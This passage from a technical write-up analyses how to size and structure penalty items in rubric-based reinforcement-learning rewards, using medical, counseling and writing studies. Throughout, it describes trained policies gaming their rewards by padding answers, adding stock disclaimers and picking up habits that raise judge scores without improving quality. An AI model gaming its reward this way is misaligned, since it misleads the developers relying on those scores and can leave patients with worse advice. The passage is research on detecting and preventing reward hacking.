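The chance $p$ can rise during training even if the answers don't improve. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger judges all rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. If lenient verdicts raised $p$ from 0.3 to 0.5 in the example above, the penalty would have to exceed 12.5 instead of 7.5.

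An author can estimate $pw$ directly with the edit test. Medical answers gained 7.3 points out of 100 by naming an item without analyzing it, which equals about 17 points in the 233-point car-accident rubric. A penalty item that caught one in four such additions would have to deduct more than 68 points. The scale stops at −10, so the author would have to make the coverage items stricter instead.

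### The weights that rubrics use

The break-even rule can be used to compare penalties across rubrics with different scales. The last column assumes that an addition has a 30 percent chance of meeting the most valuable coverage item, and shows how often it must trigger the largest penalty before it no longer raises the expected score.

| Rubrics | Largest coverage weight | Largest penalty | Trigger rate needed |
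|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 | 10 | 30% |
| Akyürek and colleagues (law and finance) | 10 | 10 | 30% |
| Sharma and colleagues (research reports) | 5 | 5 | 30% |
| Gunjal and colleagues, printed examples | 5 | 1 | Impossible |
| Gunjal and colleagues, weights used in training | 1.0 | 0.9 | 33% |

A pitfall worth −1 cannot deter an addition that earns 1.5 points on average, even if the grader penalizes it every time. Gunjal and colleagues used much better balanced weights in training. They gave essential criteria 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9, so avoiding a pitfall was worth more than meeting most coverage items.

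The table shows the harshest penalties on each scale, and many faults carry much smaller ones. Akyürek and colleagues' experts deduct 1 to 3 points for a tangent. A tangent with a 30 percent chance of earning 10 points gains 3 points on average, so a 3-point penalty applied every time cancels the gain.

Experts usually set penalty weights by how much a fault harms the reader. That is sensible for grading, but deterrence also depends on how often the judge catches the fault and how many points the added text gains. If the judge catches a minor fault only one time in ten, deterring it may require a penalty far larger than its harm justifies. In that case, it is better to lower the coverage weight or make the fault easier to detect.

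Raising the weights alone did little in one experiment. In *Eat Your Precision*, a language model increased the weights of all absence-based criteria in the training rubrics. The resulting policy wrote answers averaging 9,106 characters, compared with 9,195 under the original weights, and the share of its sentences that were both necessary and correct fell slightly, from 25.5 to 24.2 percent. Under the break-even rule, one explanation may be that padding rarely violates the existing criteria, so $q$ is close to zero and raising $v$ adds little to the product $qv$.

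### Penalties that apply only once

To see how quickly a one-off penalty for "contains any false claim" stops deterring, suppose that each added claim still earns 1.5 points on average, that one in five triggers the item independently of the others, and that the penalty is 10 points. The chance that at least one of $n$ claims triggers it is $1 - 0.8^n$, so the claims together earn

$$1.5n - 10\,(1 - 0.8^n)$$

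The last column shows what would happen if the rubric deducted 10 points for each false claim instead.

| Added claims | Coverage earned | One-off penalty | Net, one-off | Net, per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.60 | −0.60 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.88 | −0.38 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 5.90 | +0.10 | −2.0 |
| 10 | 15.0 | 8.93 | +6.07 | −5.0 |
| 20 | 30.0 | 9.88 | +20.12 | −10.0 |

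A penalty of 10 points is above the break-even value of 7.5, but four such claims still earn more than the expected penalty. A policy that has already made two gains by adding a third, which earns 1.5 points and raises the expected penalty by only 1.28. Most long answers contain far more than three claims, so this item would do little to restrain them.

The author would need a penalty of more than 30 points to deter 20 claims with a one-off item, and a short answer with a single mistake would lose just as much. If errors come in clusters, the penalty must be even larger, because an answer is less likely to contain any error and the expected penalty falls. However, the table somewhat overstates the gains for very long answers, because the policy eventually runs out of coverage items to meet.

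A per-claim penalty avoids the problem because the tenth false claim loses as much as the first. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, use a similar count to train a model that builds interactive web applications. An application that runs starts with full marks and loses an amount for each requirement it violates:

| Type of requirement | Critical fault | Major fault | Minor fault |
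|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Correct behavior | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Display | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The penalties add up without being divided by the number of requirements, so a long rubric doesn't dilute them. Most penalize missing or broken features, so they do little against padding, but adding up penalties the same way would also work for false claims.

The total deduction, however, is capped just below 1. Three missing core features, at 0.35 each, are enough to reach the cap, and further faults don't lower the score. A rubric author who caps a per-claim penalty should set the cap high enough that even the policy's worst answers don't reach it.

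*Eat Your Precision* avoids choosing $v$ by changing the reward. A judge checks each sentence and calculates precision, the share of sentences that are correct and necessary for meeting the rubric. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and coverage, which stays low if either one is low. An unneeded sentence therefore lowers the reward even if no criterion forbids it. But each unneeded sentence lowers precision less in a long answer. If half the sentences are good, adding one bad sentence takes precision from 50 to 45.5 percent in a 10-sentence answer and from 50 to 48.8 percent in a 40-sentence one.

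### How the formula scales a penalty

A rubric can deduct points for a fault, as in the formula in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), or award points for its absence, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' reward. GRPO treats the two forms alike if it divides by the standard deviation. Without that division, awarding points for absence gives a weaker signal. In a rubric with 20 positive points and one 10-point penalty item, the signal is a third weaker.

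Doubling the penalty in that rubric has different side effects in the two forms:

| | Deduction, $v=10$ | Deduction, $v=20$ | Avoidance, $v=10$ | Avoidance, $v=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a 5-point coverage item | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Value of avoiding the fault | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

In both forms, avoiding the fault goes from being worth twice as much as the coverage item to four times as much, so the break-even rule gives the same result. But in the avoidance form, the coverage item loses value. If GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the policy then learns less about coverage from this prompt than from prompts with smaller penalties. In the deduction form, prompts whose rubrics have few positive points can instead dominate training, because the same penalty lowers their scores more. When the positive points add up to only 5, a 10-point penalty lowers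 the score by 2.0, four times its effect in the 20-point rubric.

A negative score isn't necessarily a stronger penalty. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, converts the share of criteria met, from 0 to 1, into a score from −1 to 1, so an agent that fails every criterion scores −1 instead of 0. But GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the shift and leaves only the doubled differences between scores. Dividing by the standard deviation would remove the doubling too.

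A rubric author who uses negative weights should also check the divisor that normalizes the score. Gunjal and colleagues divide by the sum of all weights, which works because their training weights are all positive. If a rubric had 20 positive points and a −10 item, the divisor would be 10 and a perfect answer would score 2.0. A −20 item would make the divisor zero, and a larger penalty would make it negative, so better answers would receive lower rewards.

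### Clipping at zero

If the program clips negative scores to zero, two answers with raw scores of −0.3 and −0.5 both score 0. Training then doesn't favor the first, even though the second has more faults or fewer merits. The avoidance form needs no clipping and preserves the difference, giving the answers 0.13 and 0 in the rubric with 20 positive and 10 penalty points.

Clipping also weakens a penalty before an answer reaches zero, because an answer can't lose more than it has earned. Suppose an answer has 4 of 20 points and the policy considers adding a claim with the same chances as before: 30 percent for 5 points and, independently, 20 percent for triggering the penalty. Even if the penalty is so large that it always wipes out the score, the answer keeps its points 80 percent of the time. Its average becomes

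$$0.8 \times (4 + 1.5) = 4.4$$

That is more than the 4 points it started with, so no penalty, however large, can deter the claim. The same calculation gives this result for every answer with fewer than 6 of the 20 points. Such scores are common early in training. Mahmoud and colleagues' untrained model averaged 0.212 on HealthBench, or about 4 points out of 20.

HealthBench avoids this problem by clipping only the average score. Anyone who uses the benchmark as a training reward should leave out the clip or switch to the avoidance form. If the lowest scores would be too extreme, a floor well below zero keeps most of the differences between answers.

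### Differences within a group

GRPO learns from a penalty only if the penalty applies to some answers in a group and not to others. If all 16 answers contain the fault, each loses $v$, the mean falls by $v$, and the advantages stay the same. If no answer contains it, the penalty has no effect. A larger penalty doesn't help in either case.

The chance of getting such a group depends on how common the fault is. These figures assume that each answer has the same chance of containing it:

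| Answers with the fault | No contrast in a group of 8 | No contrast in a group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 50% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% |

If a fault is rare, the rubric author can add prompts that tend to provoke it or have the policy write more answers per prompt. When nearly every answer has the fault, the item needs to measure how severe it is. For example, once a policy has learned to write long answers, "is overly verbose" may apply to all of them, but a count of repeated points still separates the worst from the rest.

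A model learns nothing from a group of attempts at the same task if they all receive the same reward, which can happen often when the reward is only yes or no. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a reward that merged each medical rubric into a single yes-or-no verdict, and in about two thirds of the groups, every attempt received the same reward. Partly to prevent this, Jin and colleagues kept only 3,626 of 55,000 requests for training, favoring those on which the model's attempts received different rewards.

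If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a penalty's size matters only relative to the other score differences in the group. Suppose 16 answers would all score the same, but one triggers a penalty. That answer's advantage is −3.87 whether the penalty is 1 point or 10, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty.

In a more varied group, a large penalty reduces the effect of coverage on the advantage. If coverage alone gives the rewards a standard deviation of 0.10, an answer 0.10 above average has an advantage of 1. If half the answers then lose 0.50 for a fault unrelated to coverage, the standard deviation rises to 0.27, and the same lead in coverage adds only 0.37 to the advantage. An author who sets $v$ far above the break-even value may therefore teach the policy less about what to include.

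Weights can also change during training. In *MetaRubric*, each criterion has one of four severity classes: nice-to-have, should-have, must-have or contraindication. After each stage of training, a separate grading pass measures which groups of similar criteria the policy fails most often. Those groups gain weight and others lose it. This should help with faults that some answers avoid, but if every answer to a prompt has the fault, the extra weight cancels out. A contraindication that the policy has learned to avoid may also lose weight until it falls below break-even, so its weight should have a minimum.

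### Judge errors

A judge misses some faults and finds others that aren't there. Let $t$ be the true-positive rate, the share of faulty claims that the judge penalizes, and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of sound claims that it penalizes. A faulty claim loses $tv$ on average and a sound one loses $fv$, so the penalty separates them by only

$$v\,(t - f)$$

If the judge catches 80 percent of faulty claims and wrongly penalizes 10 percent of sound ones, a 10-point penalty takes an average of 8 points from faulty claims and 1 point from sound ones, a difference of 7 points. If the judge catches 50 percent of faulty claims and wrongly penalizes 30 percent of sound ones, the difference falls to 2 points. Raising the penalty to 35 points would restore the 7-point difference, but sound claims would then lose 10.5 points on average.

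False positives therefore put an upper limit on the penalty. Suppose again that an added claim earns 1.5 points on average and that one in five is false. The better judge penalizes 80 percent of the false claims and 10 percent of the true ones, or 24 percent of all claims. A policy that can't distinguish its false claims from its true ones will stop padding only if the penalty $v$ exceeds 1.5/0.24, or 6.25. But if $v$ exceeds 1.5/0.10, or 15, even true claims lose reward on average. A suitable penalty therefore lies between 6.25 and 15. With the worse judge, the range is only 4.4 to 5, and it disappears if a judge penalizes true and false claims at the same rate.

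Requiring a second judge to confirm each fault can widen the range. If two judges like the better one made independent mistakes, together they would penalize 64 percent of false claims and 1 percent of true ones, and the range would run from 11 to 150. Real judges are unlikely to do quite so well, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong and weak judges make the same kinds of mistakes.

These rates have to come from answers that people have labeled for the particular fault. A small sample gives only a rough figure. If a judge catches 40 of 50 faulty claims, for example, its true rate could plausibly be from 67 to 89 percent. A penalty near the middle of its range is therefore safer than one just above the lower end.

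### Choosing the value

The following procedure combines these calculations, using the same numbers as an example.

1. **Measure what the padding earns.** Add the unwanted kind of claim to about 100 sampled answers and score them again without the penalty item. The average gain in points is $pw$, here 1.5.
2. **Measure how often the penalty applies.** Run the item on the same edited answers and count how many additions trigger it. This rate already includes the judge's errors. If it is 24 percent, the minimum is 1.5/0.24 = 6.25 points.
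3. **Find the maximum.** Add claims that people have checked and found sound, and measure both their average gain and how often they trigger the item. If they also gain 1.5 points and trigger it 10 percent of the time, the maximum is 15.
4. **Choose a value between the two, such as 10.** If the minimum is above the maximum, or close to it, rewrite the item or get a better judge. For a fault that no amount of good content should make up for, use a cancelling condition, as Tian and colleagues do with pitfalls.
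5. **Try the value on groups of sampled answers.** Check that the penalty applies to some answers and not others, that it isn't hitting a floor at zero, and that an answer with several faults loses more than an answer with one.
6. **Repeat the measurements during training.** After the first 50 steps or so, the policy may have found additions that earn more or that the judge catches less often, and either change raises the minimum.

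## Unsafe advice, and faults that cancel credit

Good content elsewhere in an answer can't make up for some faults. If an assistant tells a person with signs of internal bleeding to wait a few days, good diet tips in the same answer hardly matter. A weighted sum only subtracts points for that fault, so a policy can offset the loss by earning enough points elsewhere. A rubric's author can instead write a cancelling condition, which removes credit that the answer would otherwise earn.

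### What medical rubrics treat as unsafe

Medical rubrics penalize many of the same dangers but deduct different amounts for them. The table includes an item from *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a framework for testing health assistants that talk with patients.

| Danger | What the item describes | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or drug | *GAPS*: an overdose, or a drug the patient must not take | Most severe of four tiers |
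| Delayed emergency care | HealthBench, leg cramps: no advice to seek immediate care for severe pain or signs of a blood clot | −10 points |
| Delayed emergency care | *PatientAgentBench*: self-care for symptoms that need emergency attention | Lowest score on the scale |
| False reassurance | Car-accident rubric: avoids stating a single certain diagnosis | +9 points for avoiding it |
| Exercise despite injury | *MoveBench*: "continue running despite increasing joint pain" | Score of zero if two of three judges flag it |

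The table doesn't include needless risky tests. In the edit test, adding one to an answer barely lowered the score, because no criterion forbade it. A rubric author could cover this gap with a standing item. *Health-SCORE* (2026) has 29 general criteria for health answers, and one of its seven categories covers whether the recommended examinations, laboratory tests and scans are appropriate.

Rubrics can also conflict over what is safe. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes PatientSafetyBench, a set of 466 patient questions. Its examples of unsafe behavior include calculating a personal dose without an adequate clinical evaluation. But *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) reports that a HealthBench judge marked a model down heavily for leaving out the dose and frequency when a user with sickle cell anemia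 asked about over-the-counter painkillers. An item about doses should therefore distinguish repeating the dose on the package from calculating one for a particular patient.

### Why rewarding warnings doesn't secure safety

An answer can meet a coverage item such as "advises the user to consult a healthcare provider" without being safer. In the earlier comparison of judges, the medical policy trained by Mahmoud and colleagues met disclaimer items 34.9 points more often, while its rated safety fell by 0.15 on a seven-point scale. On HealthBench prompts, disclaimers rose by 10.8 points with almost no change in rated safety.

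The judges' instructions put missing critical warnings at the bottom of the safety scale and appropriate caveats at the top, so useful warnings should have raised the rating. The untrained model already scored 5.76, which left limited room for improvement, and a fall of 0.15 in a single run is too small to show that training made the answers more dangerous. But the trained policy more than doubled its disclaimers with no visible improvement in safety.

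One likely reason is that a stock warning omits how soon the user should act and leaves any bad advice in place. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, those that satisfied more disclaimer items also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.42) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.19).

A better item credits an answer for recommending the right level of care. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) has the author specify the required urgency for each case and accept any suitable route to care. Naming several routes earns no credit by itself, so "see your doctor, visit a clinic or go to the emergency room" would not be enough.

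### How an answer buys back a deduction

Suppose the person with the stomach ache now mentions black, tarry stools, which can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach. A rubric for this question has 40 positive points and one penalty item:

- **Urgency:** tells the person to get emergency care now (+8); says that black stools can mean bleeding (+6)
- **Medicines:** says to stop the ibuprofen (+6); suggests acetaminophen for the back pain (+5)
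- **Background:** names other causes of stomach pain (+5); describes the tests a doctor may run (+5); gives advice on food and drink (+5)
- **Penalty:** advises waiting to see whether the symptoms pass (−10)

A short, safe answer tells the person to get emergency care and stop the ibuprofen, and explains the bleeding. A long, unsafe answer advises waiting a few days but meets every coverage item except the one about emergency care.

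| Scoring rule | Short, safe answer | Long, unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Deduction of 10 points | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Fault cancels the urgency group | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Fault cancels the whole answer | 0.50 | 0 |

Even the largest deduction on HealthBench's scale leaves the unsafe answer with the higher score. Reversing the order would take a deduction of more than 12 points, and each additional easy item worth 5 points would raise that threshold by 5.

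In this example, cancelling only the urgency group penalizes the unsafe answer less than the deduction does, because the answer loses the 6 points it earned in that group instead of 10. An author who limits a cancelling condition to one group should give that group a large share of the weight.

### Three ways to cancel credit

A fault can cancel credit within one group of criteria. The program sorts the criteria into groups, checks each group for the fault, and adds up the group scores. *RUBAS* scores tool-using AI agents this way. An agent that violates a strict criterion gets a penalty score for that whole dimension but can still earn credit in other dimensions.

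If a fault should cancel all credit, the condition has to apply to the whole response. Tian and colleagues combine two rewards for questions about images, one for the final answer and one for the rubric's positive items. If the judge confirms a pitfall, such as a claim about an object that isn't in the image, the response loses both rewards, even if its final answer is correct. Their policy outperformed one trained on final answers alone, but the two policies' rewards differed in too many ways to show how much the cancelling rule contributed.

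The same idea can be written as a multiplication. *CARE* (2026) first computes the ordinary reward $r$, then multiplies it by one verdict for each item meant to stop reward hacking:

$$r_{\text{veto}} = r \times s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_n$$

Each $s$ is 1 if the answer avoids the fault and 0 if it doesn't, so a single violation makes the reward zero. *CARE* cites *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, by Huang and colleagues (2025), as an earlier method with a similar veto.

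Some cancelling conditions apply to omissions instead. In *HealthCraft* (2026), a simulated emergency department for AI agents, failing one safety-critical criterion cancels the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) does the same when an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. These rules discourage leaving out key advice but, like omission penalties, don't discourage padding.

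Calling a rubric item essential does not by itself cancel the credit of an answer that omits it. Gunjal and colleagues told the model writing their rubrics that leaving out an essential item "invalidates the response". But their program simply added up the verdicts, so an answer that omitted one lost only that item's share of the points.

### The training comparison

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests whether changing how verdicts combine into a reward improves the trained policy. In its method, ProRubric, a language model sorts 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical decision, such as ruling out an emergency, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. The model rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause, a sentence naming faults that cancel the group's credit. The judge then returns one verdict per group.

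If $W_k$ is the total weight of the criteria in group $k$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k\,g_k}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $g_k$ is 1 only if the answer meets all the group's requirements and the failure clause doesn't apply. This makes isolated facts less valuable. Suppose a group is worth 20 points and has three criteria. If the policy meets each of the first two half the time, independently, learning to meet the third adds 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5 points on average. If it meets each of the first two 90 percent of the time, learning the third adds 16.2 points.

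For the car-accident question, the groups are emergency recognition (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and communication (20). An answer that fails emergency recognition can still earn 174 of 233 points, or 75 percent. The failure clauses name ten faults in all, and a policy can avoid at least seven of them by writing more. One fault is leaving out CT scans of both regions, so the policy could learn to recommend scans after a minor collision, when an examination might be enough.

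The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, three times under each reward. Every run lasted 300 steps, with eight answers per prompt, and used the same medical prompts and training judge. A different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the results. Appropriateness is again the score on the physician-consensus criteria, and coverage is the score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length |
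|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| Full ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Grouping the original criteria, without rewording them, recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost under the weighted sum. The gain ranged from 3.5 to 14.5 points across the three runs. Full ProRubric recovered 10.8 points. With a larger model, with 8 billion parameters, appropriateness was 29.5 under the weighted sum, 45.8 under ProRubric and 47.6 under a holistic score.

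These results favor judging criteria together but only modestly support cancelling conditions. The holistic score, which had no explicit cancelling rule, did as well as ProRubric, and so did a version that gave each group partial credit. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points on average (0.9 to 4.0 in individual runs). That may understate the clauses' effect, because the researchers removed only sentences with recognizable failure wording. In the edit test, adding a needless test lowered the reward by 1.4 points with grouping alone and by 5.8 with full ProRubric.

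The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is imperfect too. On HealthBench's consensus criteria, it scored 0.62 for agreement with physicians, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. When judging without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model to the ProRubric policy in 33 percent of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna did so in 80 percent. ProRubric was clearly better than the weighted sum on appropriateness, but it is unclear whether its policy was better than the untrained model.

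The researchers attribute the remaining gap partly to a trade-off, since the untrained model gives conservative answers that miss many requirements. Their results show that the trade-off isn't inevitable. When they trained the model to imitate a released collection of answers, each the best of six by rubric score, it reached 66.3 on appropriateness, with coverage about level with ProRubric's. However, its score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2 to 59.5.

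### Missing penalties or the weighted sum?

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that policies got worse because rubrics left out important faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the decline to the weighted sum rather than the medical criteria. Each study supports part of its own explanation, but neither rules out the other's.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges with and without the rubric, and their results indicate that better judging alone couldn't fix the reward. But they didn't train a policy on rubrics with added penalties, which they name as a next step.

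The comparison in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is better evidence of cause because the researchers changed the reward and trained again. Grouping the criteria word for word is the cleanest test. The holistic score is less clean because a judge giving one overall rating can mark an answer down for faults that aren't in the rubric. Full ProRubric also mixes the two explanations, because its failure clauses can add faults missing from the original criteria.

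The study tested a rubric that tripled the weights of critical criteria, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and gave criteria about needless tests a weight of −1. Appropriateness stayed low at 25.3. However, the criteria about needless tests made up only 2.6 percent of the total, and a deduction of 1 is far too small to show whether penalties work when single items are worth 7 to 10 points.

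Another result from the same study supports both sides. The researchers added their fixed relevance criterion, described earlier, to each kind of reward.

| Reward | Appropriateness, original criteria | With the relevance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Full ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Adding the criterion to the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, switching from the sum to ProRubric raised it by 10.8, and doing both raised it by 17.1. If either explanation were complete, fixing that problem alone should have produced nearly all of the gain. But the criterion resembles the physicians' test, which probably inflates its share of the gain.

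The balance also depends on the subject. In science, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points under the weighted sum, and grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points. ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5. The science criteria already require substantive work such as derivations, and the researchers suggest that a judge struggles to apply a group of them at once.

To separate the explanations, researchers could train policies under four rewards, using the same prompts and judge:

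1. A weighted sum of the original criteria
2. The same sum with deductions for specific missing faults
3. The original criteria in groups, with no new faults
4. The original criteria, with the faults from the second reward as cancelling conditions

The deductions would have to be above the break-even size. If missing penalties are the main problem, the second reward should recover most of the loss. If the sum is the main problem, the third should do better, and policies under the second should keep committing the listed faults while earning the points back elsewhere. Comparing the second with the fourth would show whether a fault has to cancel credit or whether deducting points is enough. Physicians should judge the results on faults that the new items don't mention.

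### What cancelling costs

Cancelling conditions discard information about how many criteria a response met. *HealthCraft* reports that models routinely meet 10 of 11 criteria and still score zero, the same as a model that meets none. GRPO can't learn from the difference between the two. In the ProRubric study, merging each rubric into a single verdict left about two thirds of the sampled groups tied. It barely changed appropriateness (36.9) but lowered coverage from 35.0 to 33.5.

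A rubric author can multiply a faulty answer's reward by 0.2 instead of zero, so that better faulty answers still score higher than worse ones. The long, unsafe answer about black stools would then score 0.16, well below the short one's 0.50. But if every answer in a group has the fault and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the 0.2 cancels out, and padding is rewarded as much as it would be without the penalty.

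Cancelling conditions also make judge errors more damaging. If the judge wrongly detects the fault in the short answer, a 10-point deduction lowers its score from 0.50 to 0.25, while a cancelling condition lowers it to zero. The risk of wrongly cancelling credit grows with the number of conditions. If each one wrongly applies to 5 percent of sound answers, independently of the others, ten conditions void about 40 percent of those answers.

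*MoveBench* reduces this risk by requiring two of three judges to agree. If the judges were independent and each made false alarms at that 5 percent rate, ten conditions would void only about 7 percent of sound answers. Real judges share some mistakes, so the true figure would be higher. Shi and colleagues compared how clinicians and GPT-4 labeled 480 answers as safe or unsafe, and found that they agreed on 88.8 percent. By the clinicians' standard, a training reward that cancelled credit on GPT-4's verdict alone would be wrong on about one answer in nine.

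Conditions that cancel credit should therefore cover only faults that are both severe and easy to confirm. In *HealthCraft*, many of the conditions concern whether the agent placed an order, which a program can check in a log. Of the faults in the *GAPS* tiers, a dangerous overdose could reasonably cancel credit, while a deduction is more suitable for choosing a second-line treatment over a better first-line one. The wording of each rubric item should include any exceptions. For example, *PatientAgentBench* normally marks an assistant down for giving advice before asking questions, but not when the symptoms clearly call for an ambulance.

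Mistakes in the rubric also do more harm when a fault cancels all credit. *JHealthBench-L* describes a HealthBench question about a patient with severe chest pain and falling blood pressure. One item took away 8 points if the answer "instructs the user on what to do when emergency services are arriving". That is good advice, and the reviewers changed the weight to +8. If the original item had cancelled all credit, every answer that told the caller to stay on the line would have scored zero.

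## What training runs show about penalties

Most of the advice so far on wording and weighing penalties rests on arithmetic or on how a judge scores edited answers. To find out how penalties affect a policy, researchers have to train it with and without them. Two such comparisons had different results. In one, removing the penalty items changed nothing. In the other, a policy trained with penalties kept most of its gains beyond the point where the same model trained without them began to get worse.

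### Penalties written in advance

Gunjal and colleagues tested their pitfalls on HealthBench. They set aside 1,000 of its prompts and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 of the rest. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the training rubrics from reference answers. A judge then scored the trained models on the 1,000 held-out prompts using the physicians' rubrics.

| Training rubric | Score |
|---|---|
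| All items | 37.2% |
| No pitfalls | 37.2% |
| No labels for importance | 38.8% |
| Essential items only | 34.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues suggest that useful pitfalls are hard for a model to write because they must cover the policy's most common or most serious mistakes, and predicting those often takes human expertise. A pitfall about a mistake the policy rarely makes has almost no effect on training.

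The wording of the pitfall items may also explain the result. Gunjal and colleagues' instructions for medical rubrics require every pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". One example in the instructions is "Does not mention identifying (B) as the correct answer", which penalizes an omission. In the positive form used for training, it becomes "identifies (B) as the correct answer", an ordinary coverage item. If o3-mini followed the same instructions here, many of the items they removed did not penalize added text.

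The test could also have missed a benefit. About three quarters of HealthBench's weight is on presence-based criteria, so a policy that padded less or made fewer false claims might score much the same. The experiment can't rule out a small effect either, because it has only one score for each setting. Elsewhere in the paper, a policy trained on rubrics from o3-mini with reference answers scored 35.9 percent on the same 1,000 prompts, 1.3 points below the 37.2 in the table. The result is good evidence that these pitfalls did little for the HealthBench score, but weak evidence about penalties in general.

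### Penalties written during training

The second comparison used a preference model as the main reward instead of a rubric. Researchers train a preference model on pairs of answers in which a person has picked the better one, and the model then gives each new answer a single score. A policy trained on that score for long enough tends to learn habits that raise the score without improving the answers.

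Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, introduced a method called Dynalize, which subtracts penalties for such habits as they appear. The reward for an answer at training step $t$ is

$$r_t = r_{\text{pref}} - 0.5 \sum_{j \in B_t} h_j$$

Here $r_{\text{pref}}$ is the preference model's score, $B_t$ is the list of penalties active at that step, and $h_j$ is 1 if the judge finds habit $j$ in the answer and 0 otherwise.

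In these preference models, if one answer's score is higher than another's by $d$, the predicted chance that people prefer it is $1/(1+e^{-d})$. A lead of 0.5, which equals the penalty for one listed habit, corresponds to 62 percent. An answer with one listed habit therefore ties with an answer that has none only if, before the penalty, the predicted chance that people prefer it is 62 percent. With three listed habits, that chance must be 82 percent.

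The list of penalties changes as training goes on:

1. Every five steps, a large model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent answers, two from each of 16 groups. Labels show which answers scored above their group's average.
2. It looks for faults in the higher-scoring answers only, since training already discourages the others. A fault has to appear in at least two groups, and a judge must be able to recognize it from a single answer.
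3. A second pass throws out any proposal that overlaps with an active penalty. At most one new penalty joins the list each time.
4. A smaller model checks every training answer against the whole list.
5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled answers in a training step triggers it.

Baldo and colleagues ran the method on two tasks. In counseling, the policy writes a counselor's next reply to a patient, and the preference model comes from psychologists' judgments. MindEval, a benchmark of conversations with simulated patients, scores the results from 1 to 6. In creative writing, the policy writes a short story, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing scores it from 0 to 100. Each run lasted 200 steps.

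| | Counseling, no penalties | Counseling, Dynalize | Writing, no penalties | Writing, Dynalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Benchmark, step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Preference score, late in training | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

The policies trained without penalties ended with higher preference scores and worse benchmark results, so the preference models were partly rewarding something other than quality. Most of the final benchmark gap comes from these policies declining after their best checkpoints. Stopping the runs at those checkpoints would have closed nearly three quarters of the gap in both tasks, but knowing when to stop would require a trustworthy outside benchmark.

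About half of the counseling gain late in training came from one of MindEval's five ratings, which covers whether replies sound natural and not formulaic. That rating rose from 2.52 to 3.66, while clinical accuracy rose only from 3.54 to 3.73. This fits the penalties, which mostly concern style and wordiness.

GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the benchmarks, which could have favored Dynalize. When two other models regraded the counseling conversations, the gaps at step 200 were larger, at 0.52 and 0.70 points. Baldo and colleagues report no such check for creative writing. Each result in the table comes from a single run.

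In counseling, over 90 percent of replies from the policy trained without penalties showed at least one of the 20 listed habits by the end of training. That policy averaged more than four habits per reply, almost triple the number at the start, while the policy trained under Dynalize averaged fewer than two. The starting average must have been around one and a half, so the penalties seem to have done more to keep these habits from spreading than to remove them.

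### Longer conversations and a retrained reward

Baldo and colleagues also checked whether a better training set-up would make the penalties unnecessary. First, they let the counseling policy write up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient. The preference model could then see the policy's earlier replies and might have marked down a phrase that kept recurring. MindEval scores still fell without penalties and stayed high with them. (The judge deducted each penalty only once per conversation, so stacking several questions in all four replies cost no more than doing it in one.)

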